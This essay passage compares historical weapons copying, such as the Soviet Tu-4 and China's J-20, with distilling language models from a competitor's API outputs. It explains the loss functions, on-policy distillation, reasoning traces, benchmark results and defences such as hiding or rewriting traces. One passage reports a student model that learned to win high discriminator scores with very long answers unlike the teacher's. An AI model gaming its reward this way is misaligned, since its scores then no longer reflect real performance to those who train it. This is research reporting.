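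Ordinary industry is less useful for copying weapons than it used to be. In the early twentieth century the same machine tools could make sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and during the First World War the carmaker Rolls-Royce delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting work on it. A modern stealth aircraft, whose shape and coating reflect very little radar back to the sender, needs far greater precision. On one such aircraft, three screws that stood less than an eighth of an inch above the surface were enough to spoil its stealth. Civilian factories don't work to that standard because their products don't need it.

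The know-how has also become harder to pass on. An early inventor could hold a whole design in his head and take it with him if he emigrated. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. Much of what they learned came from testing and repeated correction, and they never wrote it down. One defector could bring only a fraction of it.

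Gilli and Gilli test the argument by comparing two rising powers. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, an all-big-gun battleship that made every older battleship obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the new design. Germany still matched the ship within three to five years. German steelmakers and chemical firms supplied better armour and shells. At the battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets hit their targets at almost the same rate, 2.45 per cent for the British and 2.3 per cent for the Germans.

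China began work in the late 1990s on a stealth fighter to rival the American F-22. China had advantages that Germany had lacked. Hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999, and recruited engineers from Western companies. The resulting J-20 entered service in 2017. Gilli and Gilli judge it inferior to the F-22 because parts of its shape show up on radar, its software still had problems, and China had not managed to finish its intended engine, despite spending about $22 billion on military jet engines between 2010 and 2015.

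Outsiders have to judge a secret aircraft from photographs, press reports and anonymous sources, so the comparison with the F-22 is partly guesswork. China's older fighters provide firmer evidence and a closer parallel to the Tu-4. In the 1990s China bought a licence from Russia to build the Su-27, and Russian experts trained Chinese workers to assemble it. In 2004 China broke the agreement and began to make its own version, the J-11. The copy looked right and flew, but even with complete aircraft, a licence and Russian training, China struggled with the engines. At one point the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul after every thirty hours of flight, against four hundred hours for the Su-27's.

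Gilli and Gilli also claim that copying saved China little money or time. They quote estimates of $100–120 million for each J-20 and about $143 million for each F-22, and call this an advantage of 14 to 20 per cent, but the difference between those figures is 16 to 30 per cent. Unit costs are also a poor guide, since copying mainly saves on development, and Gilli and Gilli do not estimate what China spent on that. Their point about time is stronger, because each country took about twenty years to get from the start of its project to an aircraft in service.

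### Replies to Gilli and Gilli

The political scientist Robert Farley offered a different explanation for China's difficulties in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019). He pointed to export controls and intellectual property law, which keep China from buying important parts of the industrial base it would need. If he is right, some of the delay would disappear if other countries sold China those parts. He also thought Gilli and Gilli had said too little about the arms trade, through which states buy weapons and often the knowledge to make them. China got this kind of help with the Su-27, but it did not lead to a good engine.

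Farley's other objection was to the choice of cases. According to *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), in which Gilli and Gilli replied to him, he argued that the *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies, so a navy that had the parts could follow once it had seen the arrangement, whereas stealth was a newer kind of technology. In the second part of their reply, Gilli and Gilli answered that the science of stealth was hardly secret. A Soviet physicist had explained in print how to reduce radar reflections in 1962, and Russia and China had both examined the F-117 wreck, yet in 2019 no country could rival the United States in stealth.

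The answer supports their claim that knowing the principle is not enough, but it does not resolve Farley's objection. A battleship of 1906 and a stealth fighter of 2005 differ in much more than age, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in difficulty is due to time. The Tu-4 is also hard to explain by the number of parts alone. By Hardesty's figure the B-29 had about 105,000 parts, yet the Soviets copied it in two years because they had a large aircraft industry, a dictator's backing and an adequate engine of their own. The Sidewinder was newer than the B-29 and much simpler, but it took about as long to copy. A weapon's date therefore matters less than how far its production requirements exceed what the copier's factories can already do.

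A country that copies slowly can still make a lot of progress. *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), published by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government, attributes most of the Chinese military's present capabilities to absorbing foreign technology. It cites the Pentagon's 2021 judgement that China was at or near the frontier in many advanced technologies, but also lists the difficulty of copying as a limit on this strategy. Gilli and Gilli's evidence ends in early 2019, little more than a year after the J-20 entered service, so it can show that copying was slow up to then but not that it failed. They also deny that China is bound to fail.

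### The copier's own industry

The successful copiers had what management scholars call absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* that a firm's ability to do this depends largely on the related knowledge it already has. Gilli and Gilli apply the term to states, and include laboratories, factories and test sites as well as skilled people.

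Absorptive capacity explains why similar samples helped some copiers much more than others. Yaita Kinbei lacked one technique, which a visiting blacksmith could show him. A Native gunsmith in New England lacked mines, furnaces and powder mills, which no visitor could have brought in a season. Tupolev also lacked a great deal, but his state could order hundreds of factories to supply it. In distillation, the student model is similarly limited by its pretraining.

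Stolen documents alone were not enough for the Soviet navy to copy the propellers that kept American submarines quiet. Gilli and Gilli write that the navy learned from the spy John Walker and his associates how the United States made them. Making them required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviet Union could build.

A country can also lose absorptive capacity. When the US Navy needed more of a material code-named Fogbank to refurbish its nuclear warheads, it found that few records survived from the 1980s and that almost everyone who had made it had retired or left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. In 2017, six years after F-22 production stopped, the US Air Force estimated that restarting it would cost $10 billion, even though it owned the aircraft, the drawings and the rights. That was a quarter of what it had paid for the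 entire fleet.

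## How a student model is trained on a teacher's outputs

Unlike Tupolev's engineers, the researchers who developed distillation owned the original. They wanted a smaller model that cost less to run but behaved like their own large model, and they could read all of the large model's internal values. A laboratory that distils a competitor's model has to use a reduced version of their method, because an API returns little more than text.

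### The original method

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, three researchers at Google, gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Averaging the predictions of many networks gave better results than using one, but running them all for large numbers of users took too much computation. The researchers therefore trained a single network to reproduce the averaged predictions. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that this could work.

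A network that sorts photographs computes a probability for every label it has, including the wrong ones. In Hinton and colleagues' example, it gives a photograph of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck, but a far larger one than it gives to a carrot. A person labelling the photograph would write only "BMW". A student trained on the network's probabilities also learns which wrong labels are close to right, so it learns more from each photograph.

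A language model does the same with tokens. To choose the next one, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T)

Here vᵢ is the teacher's logit for token i, and pᵢ is the resulting probability. The exponential function, exp, makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum over all tokens j makes the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, which the researcher chooses. A temperature of 1 gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher one evens them out, so unlikely tokens get a larger share.

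The student has its own logits, and the same formula with the same temperature turns them into its probabilities, qᵢ. Training then makes the following number, called the loss, as small as possible:

L = (1 − α) · T² · (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + α · (−log s)

The sum −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ measures how far the student is from the teacher, and it is smallest when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher does. The term −log s is the ordinary training loss, where s is the student's probability, at temperature 1, for the token that actually comes next in the training text. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the ordinary loss counts, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a low value. Raising the temperature divides the adjustments that come from matching the teacher by roughly T², so the factor T² keeps the balance between the two parts roughly the same when the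 temperature changes.

### A vocabulary of three words

Suppose a vocabulary contains only "plug", "bolt" and "spoon", and a model has to continue the sentence "The smith closed the barrel with a". The teacher's logits for these words are 4, 3 and 0. The untrained student gives each word a probability of one third. The last two columns show how far one training step pushes each of the student's logits up or down, before scaling by the step size, with T = 1 and α = 0.

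| Word | Teacher's logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 | Push from the full distribution | Push from one sampled "plug" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plug | 4 | 72% | 57% | +0.39 | +0.67 |
| bolt | 3 | 27% | 35% | −0.07 | −0.33 |
| spoon | 0 | 1% | 8% | −0.32 | −0.33 |

Training pushes each word's score up or down in proportion to the target probability minus the student's. With the teacher's full distribution as the target, "spoon" falls nearly five times as far as "bolt", so the student learns from one example that a bolt is a sensible answer and a spoon is not. If the student is given only the word the teacher happened to write, the target is 100 per cent for "plug" and zero for the others, so "bolt" falls exactly as far as "spoon".

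The two targets would also lead the student to different final probabilities. The loss starts at 1.10 with both. With the full distribution, the lowest possible loss is 0.64, reached when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. With the single word, the loss can fall to zero, but only if the student becomes certain of "plug", even though the teacher is not certain.

Sampling the teacher many times corrects this. The teacher writes "bolt" in about 27 samples out of 100, and over thousands of samples the pushes average out to those of the full distribution. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, makes the same point about real models. But rare words take many samples to show up. After ten samples there is an 88 per cent chance that "spoon" has not appeared, and after a hundred the chance is still about one in four. Real vocabularies contain tens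 of thousands of tokens. Once an answer is a few dozen tokens long, the teacher will hardly ever write the same opening twice, so the student usually gets only one sample at each point after that.

Hinton and colleagues tested how much information the small probabilities contain. They removed every 3 from the student's training set of handwritten digits, so its only information about 3s came from the probabilities the teacher gave "3" on images of other digits, such as a 2 that looked slightly like a 3. The student then answered "3" too rarely, but after they raised a single parameter, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. They chose the size of this correction using the test images, which makes the result look better than it should, but the student could hardly have come close without information about 3s from the teacher.

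### What an API leaves out

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, adapted distillation to machine translation, where the output is a sentence instead of a label. They trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities at every word. They also tried a simpler method, in which the teacher translated all the training sentences and the student trained on those translations as if people had written them.

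Training on the teacher's translations requires only their text, but it discards information about the many other ways the teacher could have translated each sentence. Between German and English, the translation used for training accounted on average for only 1.3 per cent of the teacher's total probability. Training on the translations still did better than word-by-word matching from English to German, so the method can work well despite the lost information.

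Outsiders have to train the student on the teacher's text. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026), Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps build the open Olmo models, writes that distillation in the technical sense is impossible with models behind an API, because they do not expose the necessary information. He prefers to describe today's practice as training on synthetic data, meaning data written by another model.

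Some APIs have returned a few token probabilities along with the text. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that gave the probabilities of up to five of the most likely tokens at each position, and a 2025 copy of the specification, Bump.sh's *Create chat completion*, puts the limit at 20. According to OpenAI's reference page, newer reasoning models may not support every option. Twenty tokens would often cover most of the probability at a position, so they give more information than a single sampled token. However, the option covers only text the teacher has written, so a laboratory cannot use it to score the student's text.

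### From prompts to a trained student

A laboratory that can see only the teacher's text starts by choosing prompts. The prompts determine what the student can learn, since answers about cooking will not show it how the teacher writes code. The laboratory can collect prompts from people, take them from published sets, or have a model write new ones from a few examples. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026), says that getting prompts is now often the hardest part, and that the usual number is around a million.

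The laboratory then sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the answers, which have become much longer over time. According to Lambert's course slides, *Lecture 7*, Stanford's Alpaca, a public collection from 2023, has 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 190 per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, a public collection that researchers made in 2025 to train reasoning models, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt.

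The laboratory then filters the answers, removing duplicates, answers that break off halfway and answers that are wrong. A program can check a maths answer against the known solution, or run a piece of code against its tests. Essays can't be checked this way, so laboratories often have another model rate them. If the laboratory asks the teacher for several answers to each hard question and keeps only the correct ones, the stored examples will be better on average than the teacher's usual work.

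The student then trains on the remaining data through supervised fine-tuning. It predicts each token of a stored answer, without generating answers of its own, and training raises the probability of the token that the teacher wrote. This is the calculation in the last column of the table, repeated for every token in the collection.

The most capable model doesn't always make the best teacher. According to Lambert, the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and a smaller, less obvious model often works better. In other cases, researchers found that a particular teacher's answers made the student worse. It is often unclear why, and laboratories have to find out by experiment.

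After fine-tuning, the student attempts tasks itself, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to good results. Lambert describes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process that also includes more filtered data and much reinforcement learning. Beren, a blogger who works at the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that a teacher's answers mostly give the student a starting point and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning. Both have a professional interest in this view, since Lambert builds open models and Zyphra distils other companies' models. However, the view fits how the two kinds of training work.

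### Answers, grades and tasks

A teacher model can write example answers, grade the student's attempts, or write new tasks. Laboratories use their own models for all three, but some are easier than others for an outsider to do at scale.

Example answers are the easiest outputs to collect from the teacher. Each answer takes one request, and the laboratory can send the requests weeks before training begins and reuse the answers for later students. The teacher can write tasks in bulk just as easily, but a task is only useful for reinforcement learning if there is a way to score the attempts. For complicated tasks, such as repairing a large program, the laboratory has to build much of the test environment itself.

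Having the teacher grade the student's attempts takes far more requests than collecting example answers, because every attempt needs its own grade. For a laboratory with 100,000 tasks, collecting one example answer per task takes 100,000 requests. If training goes through the tasks ten times, and the student attempts each task eight times on every pass, grading takes eight million requests. The grades also have to arrive while training is running, so if the teacher's owner closes the account, the laboratory's chips may sit idle.

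The price of using a teacher as a grader depends on what it has to read. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that a single judgement costs less than one cent from a model such as GPT-4o and a dollar or more from a human. At the model's price, eight million grades for short answers would cost less than $80,000. Grading long attempts or using stronger graders costs far more, and Lambert thinks the strongest models are too expensive for the job and their grades too messy to help much. Anthropic says one Chinese laboratory used Claude as a grader, but Lambert considers the reported numbers too small for more than an experiment.

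A laboratory can avoid most of these requests by having the teacher write a rubric, a checklist for judging answers to one task. If the task is to suggest five artefacts for a museum exhibition, the rubric might require exactly five, each from a different culture. A cheaper model on the laboratory's own computers can then apply the rubric to every attempt, so the teacher responds only once per task. The grades will be cruder than the teacher's own, and they depend on the cheaper model reading the answers correctly.

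### Why reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts

In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task several times, and each attempt receives a score. Training makes the attempts that scored well more likely and the others less likely. The aim is to raise the student's average score over its own attempts, weighted by how often it makes each one. This average differs from the average over the teacher's attempts.

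In principle, a laboratory could correct for this by weighting each of the teacher's answers by the student's probability of writing it, divided by the teacher's. This fails for long answers. If the student gives each token 0.9 times the probability that the teacher gave it, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 10⁻⁴⁶, so the answer has almost no effect on training. The method also needs the teacher's probabilities, which an outsider usually doesn't have.

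The student also has to learn from its own attempts, because a perfect solution by the teacher does not show it which of its own habits lead to wrong answers. If the student keeps dropping a minus sign, it has to drop one, get a low score and be trained not to. Lambert points out in Interconnects that producing these attempts takes up most of the computing in reinforcement learning, and that this work cannot come from another model, so the laboratory has to do it on its own chips.

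A teacher's answers can still help reinforcement learning get started. If the student fails every attempt at a hard task, all its scores are the same and training has no successful attempts to reinforce. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers can get it to succeed sometimes. Beren notes that this help is not essential, because DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 model to reason by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a pretrained model. He adds that this was less efficient and the results were somewhat odd.

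### On-policy distillation

A student model that is scored only at the end of an attempt can learn that its answer was wrong, but not where it went wrong. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to learning chess without a coach, from wins and losses alone. It compares training on a teacher's answers to watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner ends up in.

When a student learns from its teacher's outputs, its errors can compound as its answers get longer. Suppose that a student makes a mistake once in 10,000 tokens on average, and that every token after the mistake is also wrong. An answer of 100 tokens will then contain half a wrong token on average, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 50, or a hundred times as many. Lambert's textbook cites a theoretical result from imitation learning with the same pattern, but treats it only as an analogy because the proof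 assumes simpler choices than a language model makes.

Distillation is called on-policy when the student writes the training text itself. The teacher then assesses every token of that text. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) presents a version in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each point in the student's own text. It starts with students that have already been fine-tuned, since a teacher cannot give much useful guidance on gibberish.

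In Thinking Machines Lab's version, each token that the student writes gets the score

log (teacher's probability) − log (student's probability)

In the three-word example, a student that gives each word a probability of one third would get +0.77 for writing "plug", −0.23 for "bolt" and −3.23 for "spoon". Reinforcement learning then uses these scores instead of a single score at the end. In one example, a small model was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan, and it did the arithmetic without considering that the ice would melt. The tokens that began this wrong line of reasoning got the largest penalties. The final answer got almost none, because it followed from the reasoning before it.

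On-policy distillation can take much less computing than ordinary reinforcement learning. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen3 models reported a higher maths score with about a tenth of the computing. However, the teacher's owner has to reveal the probabilities the teacher assigns to text it did not write, and the two models usually need to divide text into tokens in the same way. The method therefore works best within one company's family of models, or with an open-weight teacher. Even then it can fail. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that the teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning, and that the teacher must have abilities the student lacks.

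*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a method that needs only the teacher's text. The researchers collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts, then trained a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish these answers from the student's. They rewarded the student for answers that the discriminator classified as the teacher's. The discriminator runs on the laboratory's own computers and can score as many attempts as the laboratory likes, but it has to keep training alongside the student. When the researchers stopped training it, the student learned within about 300 steps to get high scores with very long answers that no longer resembled the teacher's.

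The discriminator gives one score for a whole answer, so the student still does not learn which token was wrong. The score also measures how closely an answer resembles the teacher's, so a wrong answer can score well. The method gives an outsider feedback on the student's own attempts, but this feedback is much coarser than the teacher's probabilities would be.

### Why reasoning traces matter

A student trained only on the answer to 17 × 24 has to learn to produce 408 in one step. A reasoning trace might include the steps 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408. The student can learn to predict each step and apply the same method to other numbers.

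On harder problems a trace may run to thousands of tokens and include false starts, checks and corrections. These steps, which a polished answer leaves out, show the student how to notice and recover from mistakes. Lambert thinks answers from today's reasoning models would be very hard to train on without the traces.

Providers have therefore stopped returning raw reasoning traces. Anthropic's documentation page *Extended thinking* (2025) states that Claude 4 models return a summary of their reasoning, and gives preventing misuse as a reason. In 2026 Anthropic told developers that they would never see the raw reasoning, and that many models omitted even the summary by default. Customers still pay for the hidden tokens. Google also stopped showing Gemini's traces, and Lambert thinks this was probably for fear of distillation.

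A summary of the reasoning trace may still show which approach the model took, but it skips the small steps the student needs to practise. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its whole trace, and Lambert says developers now distil from these models more often for this reason. Hiding traces therefore protects a company's lead only to the extent that its model reasons better than the best open ones.

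### Structure and behaviour

A smith can study a gun's structure without firing it, but a laboratory that queries a model through an API can only record its answers and can't inspect its structure or even count its weights.

Knowing the original's dimensions matters less for distilling a model than for copying a gun. Hinton and colleagues suggested thinking of a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, separate from the weights that produce it. A student can learn part of that mapping with a different design and far fewer weights. The smallest students that Agarwal and colleagues trained were 38 times smaller than their teacher. A laboratory doesn't need to know its teacher's dimensions, whereas Tupolev's engineers had to measure every part of the B-29 to copy it.

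The teacher's mapping from prompts to answers covers every possible prompt, but the laboratory sees answers only to the prompts it sends. Where those answers don't guide the student, its output depends on its pretraining.

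## How much capability passes to the student

Researchers measure how much a student gains by testing it before and after it trains on the teacher's outputs and comparing both scores with the teacher's. If the student scores 10 per cent before training and 30 per cent after, and the teacher scores 50 per cent, the training has closed half the gap.

Many of the newest tests measure agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps instead of answering once. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, an agent types commands into a computer to complete 89 tasks, such as installing software or repairing a program. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, used it to test students trained on trajectories, which are recordings of a teacher's commands and the computer's output. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 3.4 per cent before this training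 and 24.3 per cent after training on about 15,300 trajectories from its teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2. The teacher scores 39.6 per cent, so the student closed 58 per cent of the gap. GPT-5.5 had the highest score in their comparison, 82 per cent, but it ran inside different software, which also affects the result.

Another project had trained the same model on 490,500 trajectories and reached 27.4 per cent, so 32 times as much data added only three points. When Yang and colleagues trained students on samples of that collection no larger than their own dataset, the students scored only 17 to 20 per cent, which suggests that the choice of tasks mattered as well as the number.

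*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar benefit from careful selection. The researchers collected 1,800 trajectories of models repairing software and used the known correct repairs to identify the useful steps. Their students solved up to 10.8 percentage points more problems than students trained on trajectories checked only for a successful ending. Other developers still train on far more trajectories, such as the roughly 430,000 in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), most of them from the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

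### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Early student models looked much better than they were. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained several open models to imitate ChatGPT, including versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion weights. They used up to 150 million tokens of training text, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

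About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70 per cent of the best student's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. The students had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA model did the same 13 per cent of the time and the student did so 81 per cent of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT itself on a second attempt. In one example, the student explained a machine-learning method in a confident, well-organised answer that was completely wrong.

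Tests with known answers revealed weaknesses that the raters had missed. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, ChatGPT scored 31 per cent. The larger LLaMA model scored 20 per cent before training on the conversations and 15 per cent afterwards. The training did not improve its scores on programming or general knowledge either.

Gudibande and colleagues also trained both students for this one test, using 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT generated in the style of ten from the Natural Questions collection. The larger student then scored 27 per cent, closing almost two thirds of the gap with ChatGPT. The smaller one rose from 17 to 22 per cent, closing about a third.

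The 6,000 examples probably did not teach the student most of the facts it needed, since the test covers a huge range of subjects. The test accepts only exact matches, so a correct answer inside a polite paragraph gets no credit. The narrow training taught the student to answer in a few words, and probably helped it use facts it already had. The fall from 20 to 15 per cent may have a similar cause. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that the conversations' chatty style clashed with the tests, so the student may not have forgotten anything.

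Their other main finding was that starting from a larger model steadily improved the scores, while adding more ChatGPT conversations did not. But their student models had learned mostly from ordinary chat answers, and within two years researchers had a better kind of text to train on.

### Training on reasoning traces

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on 800,000 examples that R1 had written, and used no reinforcement learning.

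DeepSeek also measured how much the teacher had contributed. It trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on R1's examples and another by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps, on mathematics, programming and science problems. The table gives the percentage of problems each copy solved. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high school students, GPQA Diamond consists of doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems.

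| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Trained on R1's examples | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled copy scored clearly higher on every test. DeepSeek tried only one reinforcement learning recipe here, so a better one might have narrowed the difference. But a student with a good teacher can skip most of the search for methods that work, because the teacher has already done it. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion weights produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the model tended to repeat itself as its answers grew longer. A distilled student of the same size, built on a different base model, scored 55.5 per cent.

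Even 1,000 examples can have a large effect. *s1* (2025) fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 examples with reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.0. The student nearly matched its teacher on AIME 2024, with help from a simple technique that controls how long the model reasons before it answers. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size did better, but it was trained on 800 times as many examples. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Gemini's traces in s1 were later replaced with R1's.

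In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) used a much smaller student and much more data, fine-tuning a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on the 1.2 million examples of OpenThoughts 3. Its score rose from 15 to 69 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 16.3 to 51.7 per cent on recent LiveCodeBench problems. The team had run more than 1,000 experiments to choose its training data and used AIME 2024 to compare the results, which may have inflated that score. The student's score on AIME 2025, which the team had set aside until the end, rose from 8 to 53.3 per cent, so most of the improvement was real.

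The student did not improve on one test, Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard questions on specialist subjects. Its score on the multiple-choice questions fell from 12.7 to 10.2 per cent, and several other distilled models in the comparison scored about the same. Its training had more than quadrupled its score on competition mathematics, but the questions in Humanity's Last Exam may be too hard for a model of this size.

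*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite a teacher's reasoning traces to make them bad training material, while keeping the final answers correct. This cut the students' accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent, and stronger students lost more. So the students were learning from the reasoning steps as well as the answers, and a capable student could learn bad steps as readily as good ones.

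Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, removed all the working from the teacher's answers. He trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on a Qwen3 model's answers to 10,000 prompts. The student solved 67.8 per cent of 500 competition problems when trained on answers that included the working, and 31.4 per cent when trained on the final answers alone. Its programming did not get worse without the working, probably because a program already contains the steps of the solution.

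This is weaker evidence than it looks of how much working a student can learn, because Guha and colleagues measured 70.8 per cent for the same student model, on the same kind of test, before any training. Their test settings may have differed from Jiang's, but training on the working seems to have left the student about where it started, while training on bare answers seems to have damaged a skill it already had. A student that trains on answers such as "42" learns to skip the steps it used to write.

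### Choosing the teacher

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula for the student's loss that depends on the size of the student, the number of tokens it trains on, the size of the teacher and the number of tokens the teacher trained on. A second formula estimates the computing that distillation requires:

C ≈ 3 · F(student) · Dₛ + F(teacher) · (a · Dₛ + 3b · Dₜ)

F is the number of calculations a model needs to process one token, Dₛ is the number of tokens the student trains on, and Dₜ is the number the teacher trained on. Training on a token takes about three times as many calculations as only processing it. The numbers a and b, each between 0 and 1, set how much of the teacher's work to include, where a applies to processing the student's training text and b applies to the teacher's pretraining.

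If the teacher needs ten times as many calculations per token as the student, then for every token the student trains on, training the student takes 3 units of computation and running the teacher takes 10, for a total of 13. A teacher twice as large would raise the total to 23. If the first teacher trained on 100 times as many tokens as the student, its pretraining adds another 3,000 units, but a laboratory that uses someone else's teacher does not pay for this directly, so it can set b to zero. The formula assumes that the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, so it only roughly describes training on text from an API. Still, a larger teacher can add a lot of computation, so it should teach the student noticeably more.

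A stronger model sometimes teaches less. Guha and colleagues collected answers to the same questions from R1 and from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and trained the same student model on 31,600 examples from each. R1 beat QwQ by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on a set of Indian engineering entrance exams, but the students trained on QwQ's answers scored about two points higher on average, for both programming and mathematics questions. The choice of teacher clearly matters, since students trained on answers from Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 14 to 15 points lower than QwQ's.

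*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports the opposite order. Its developers also used questions from OpenThoughts 3, but their best student learned from a later, stronger version of R1 and their weakest from QwQ. The two teams may have used different students or training settings, and neither result is enough to establish a general rule.

In 2026 Yang and colleagues found a much larger mismatch on agent tasks. They took about 8,100 tasks that four teachers had all solved, then trained the same two students on each teacher's trajectories. The table shows scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 as percentages.

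| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average steps per task | Student with 8 billion weights | Student with 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

The strongest agent produced the weakest students, and the weakest agent produced the strongest. Yang and colleagues think this is because DeepSeek-V3.2 listed and read files before acting and checked the results of its commands, whereas Claude often went straight to the solution. A student can copy the habit of checking and use it on new tasks, but a short solution to one task is less useful for the next.

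They tested this explanation by keeping DeepSeek's checking commands in the training text but no longer training the student to produce them. The larger student's score fell from 20.6 to 13.8 per cent. Training on fewer steps may explain part of the fall, but the score also fell more when they left out relevant checks than when they left out the same number of others. The larger student also scored slightly higher after training on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed attempts than after training on 8,100 of Claude's successful ones.

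The teachers differed mainly in how they worked, which the person writing the prompts can influence. When Yang and colleagues instructed Claude to inspect the files thoroughly before changing anything, the larger student's score rose from 15.4 to 19.5 per cent. Claude had also written the tasks and their reference solutions, which may be one reason it needed so few steps. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Claude is a poor teacher in general, but a laboratory that simply collects answers from the strongest model may get less than it expects.

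### The student's pretraining as the limit

A student's pretraining strongly affects what it can learn, whatever the teacher. DeepSeek's students with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights all trained on the same examples, but scored 28.9, 55.5, 69.7 and 72.6 per cent respectively on AIME 2024. Size was only part of the reason. A Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 70 per cent on AIME, slightly below the Qwen model with 32 billion, but beat it on GPQA Diamond by 65.2 to 62.1 per cent. Both had the same teacher, so the difference must come mainly from how Meta and Alibaba pretrained them.

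DeepSeek pointed out that its smallest student had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in mathematics. On AIME it scored 28.9 per cent against GPT-4o's 9.3. It also had a higher rating than both on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. But on GPQA Diamond it scored 33.8 against GPT-4o's 49.9, and on LiveCodeBench it scored about half as much as GPT-4o.

Methods are easier to pass on than facts because a student can reuse a method. If a trace shows the student how to check a calculation by doing it another way, the student can do the same on thousands of other problems, and every further trace that includes a check reinforces the habit. Facts are mostly separate. A student that learns who designed one bridge still doesn't know who designed another, so it needs examples of roughly as many facts as it is supposed to learn.

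R1's own scores suggest that even extensive post-training adds few facts. DeepSeek built both R1 and its ordinary chat model, V3, on the same pretrained model. On AIME 2024, V3 scored 39.2 per cent and R1 79.8. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, V3 scored 24.9 and R1 30.1, and on the Chinese version R1 did worse than V3. Thinking for longer is unlikely to supply the missing facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) bases its conclusion on tests of 14 models, including students distilled from R1.

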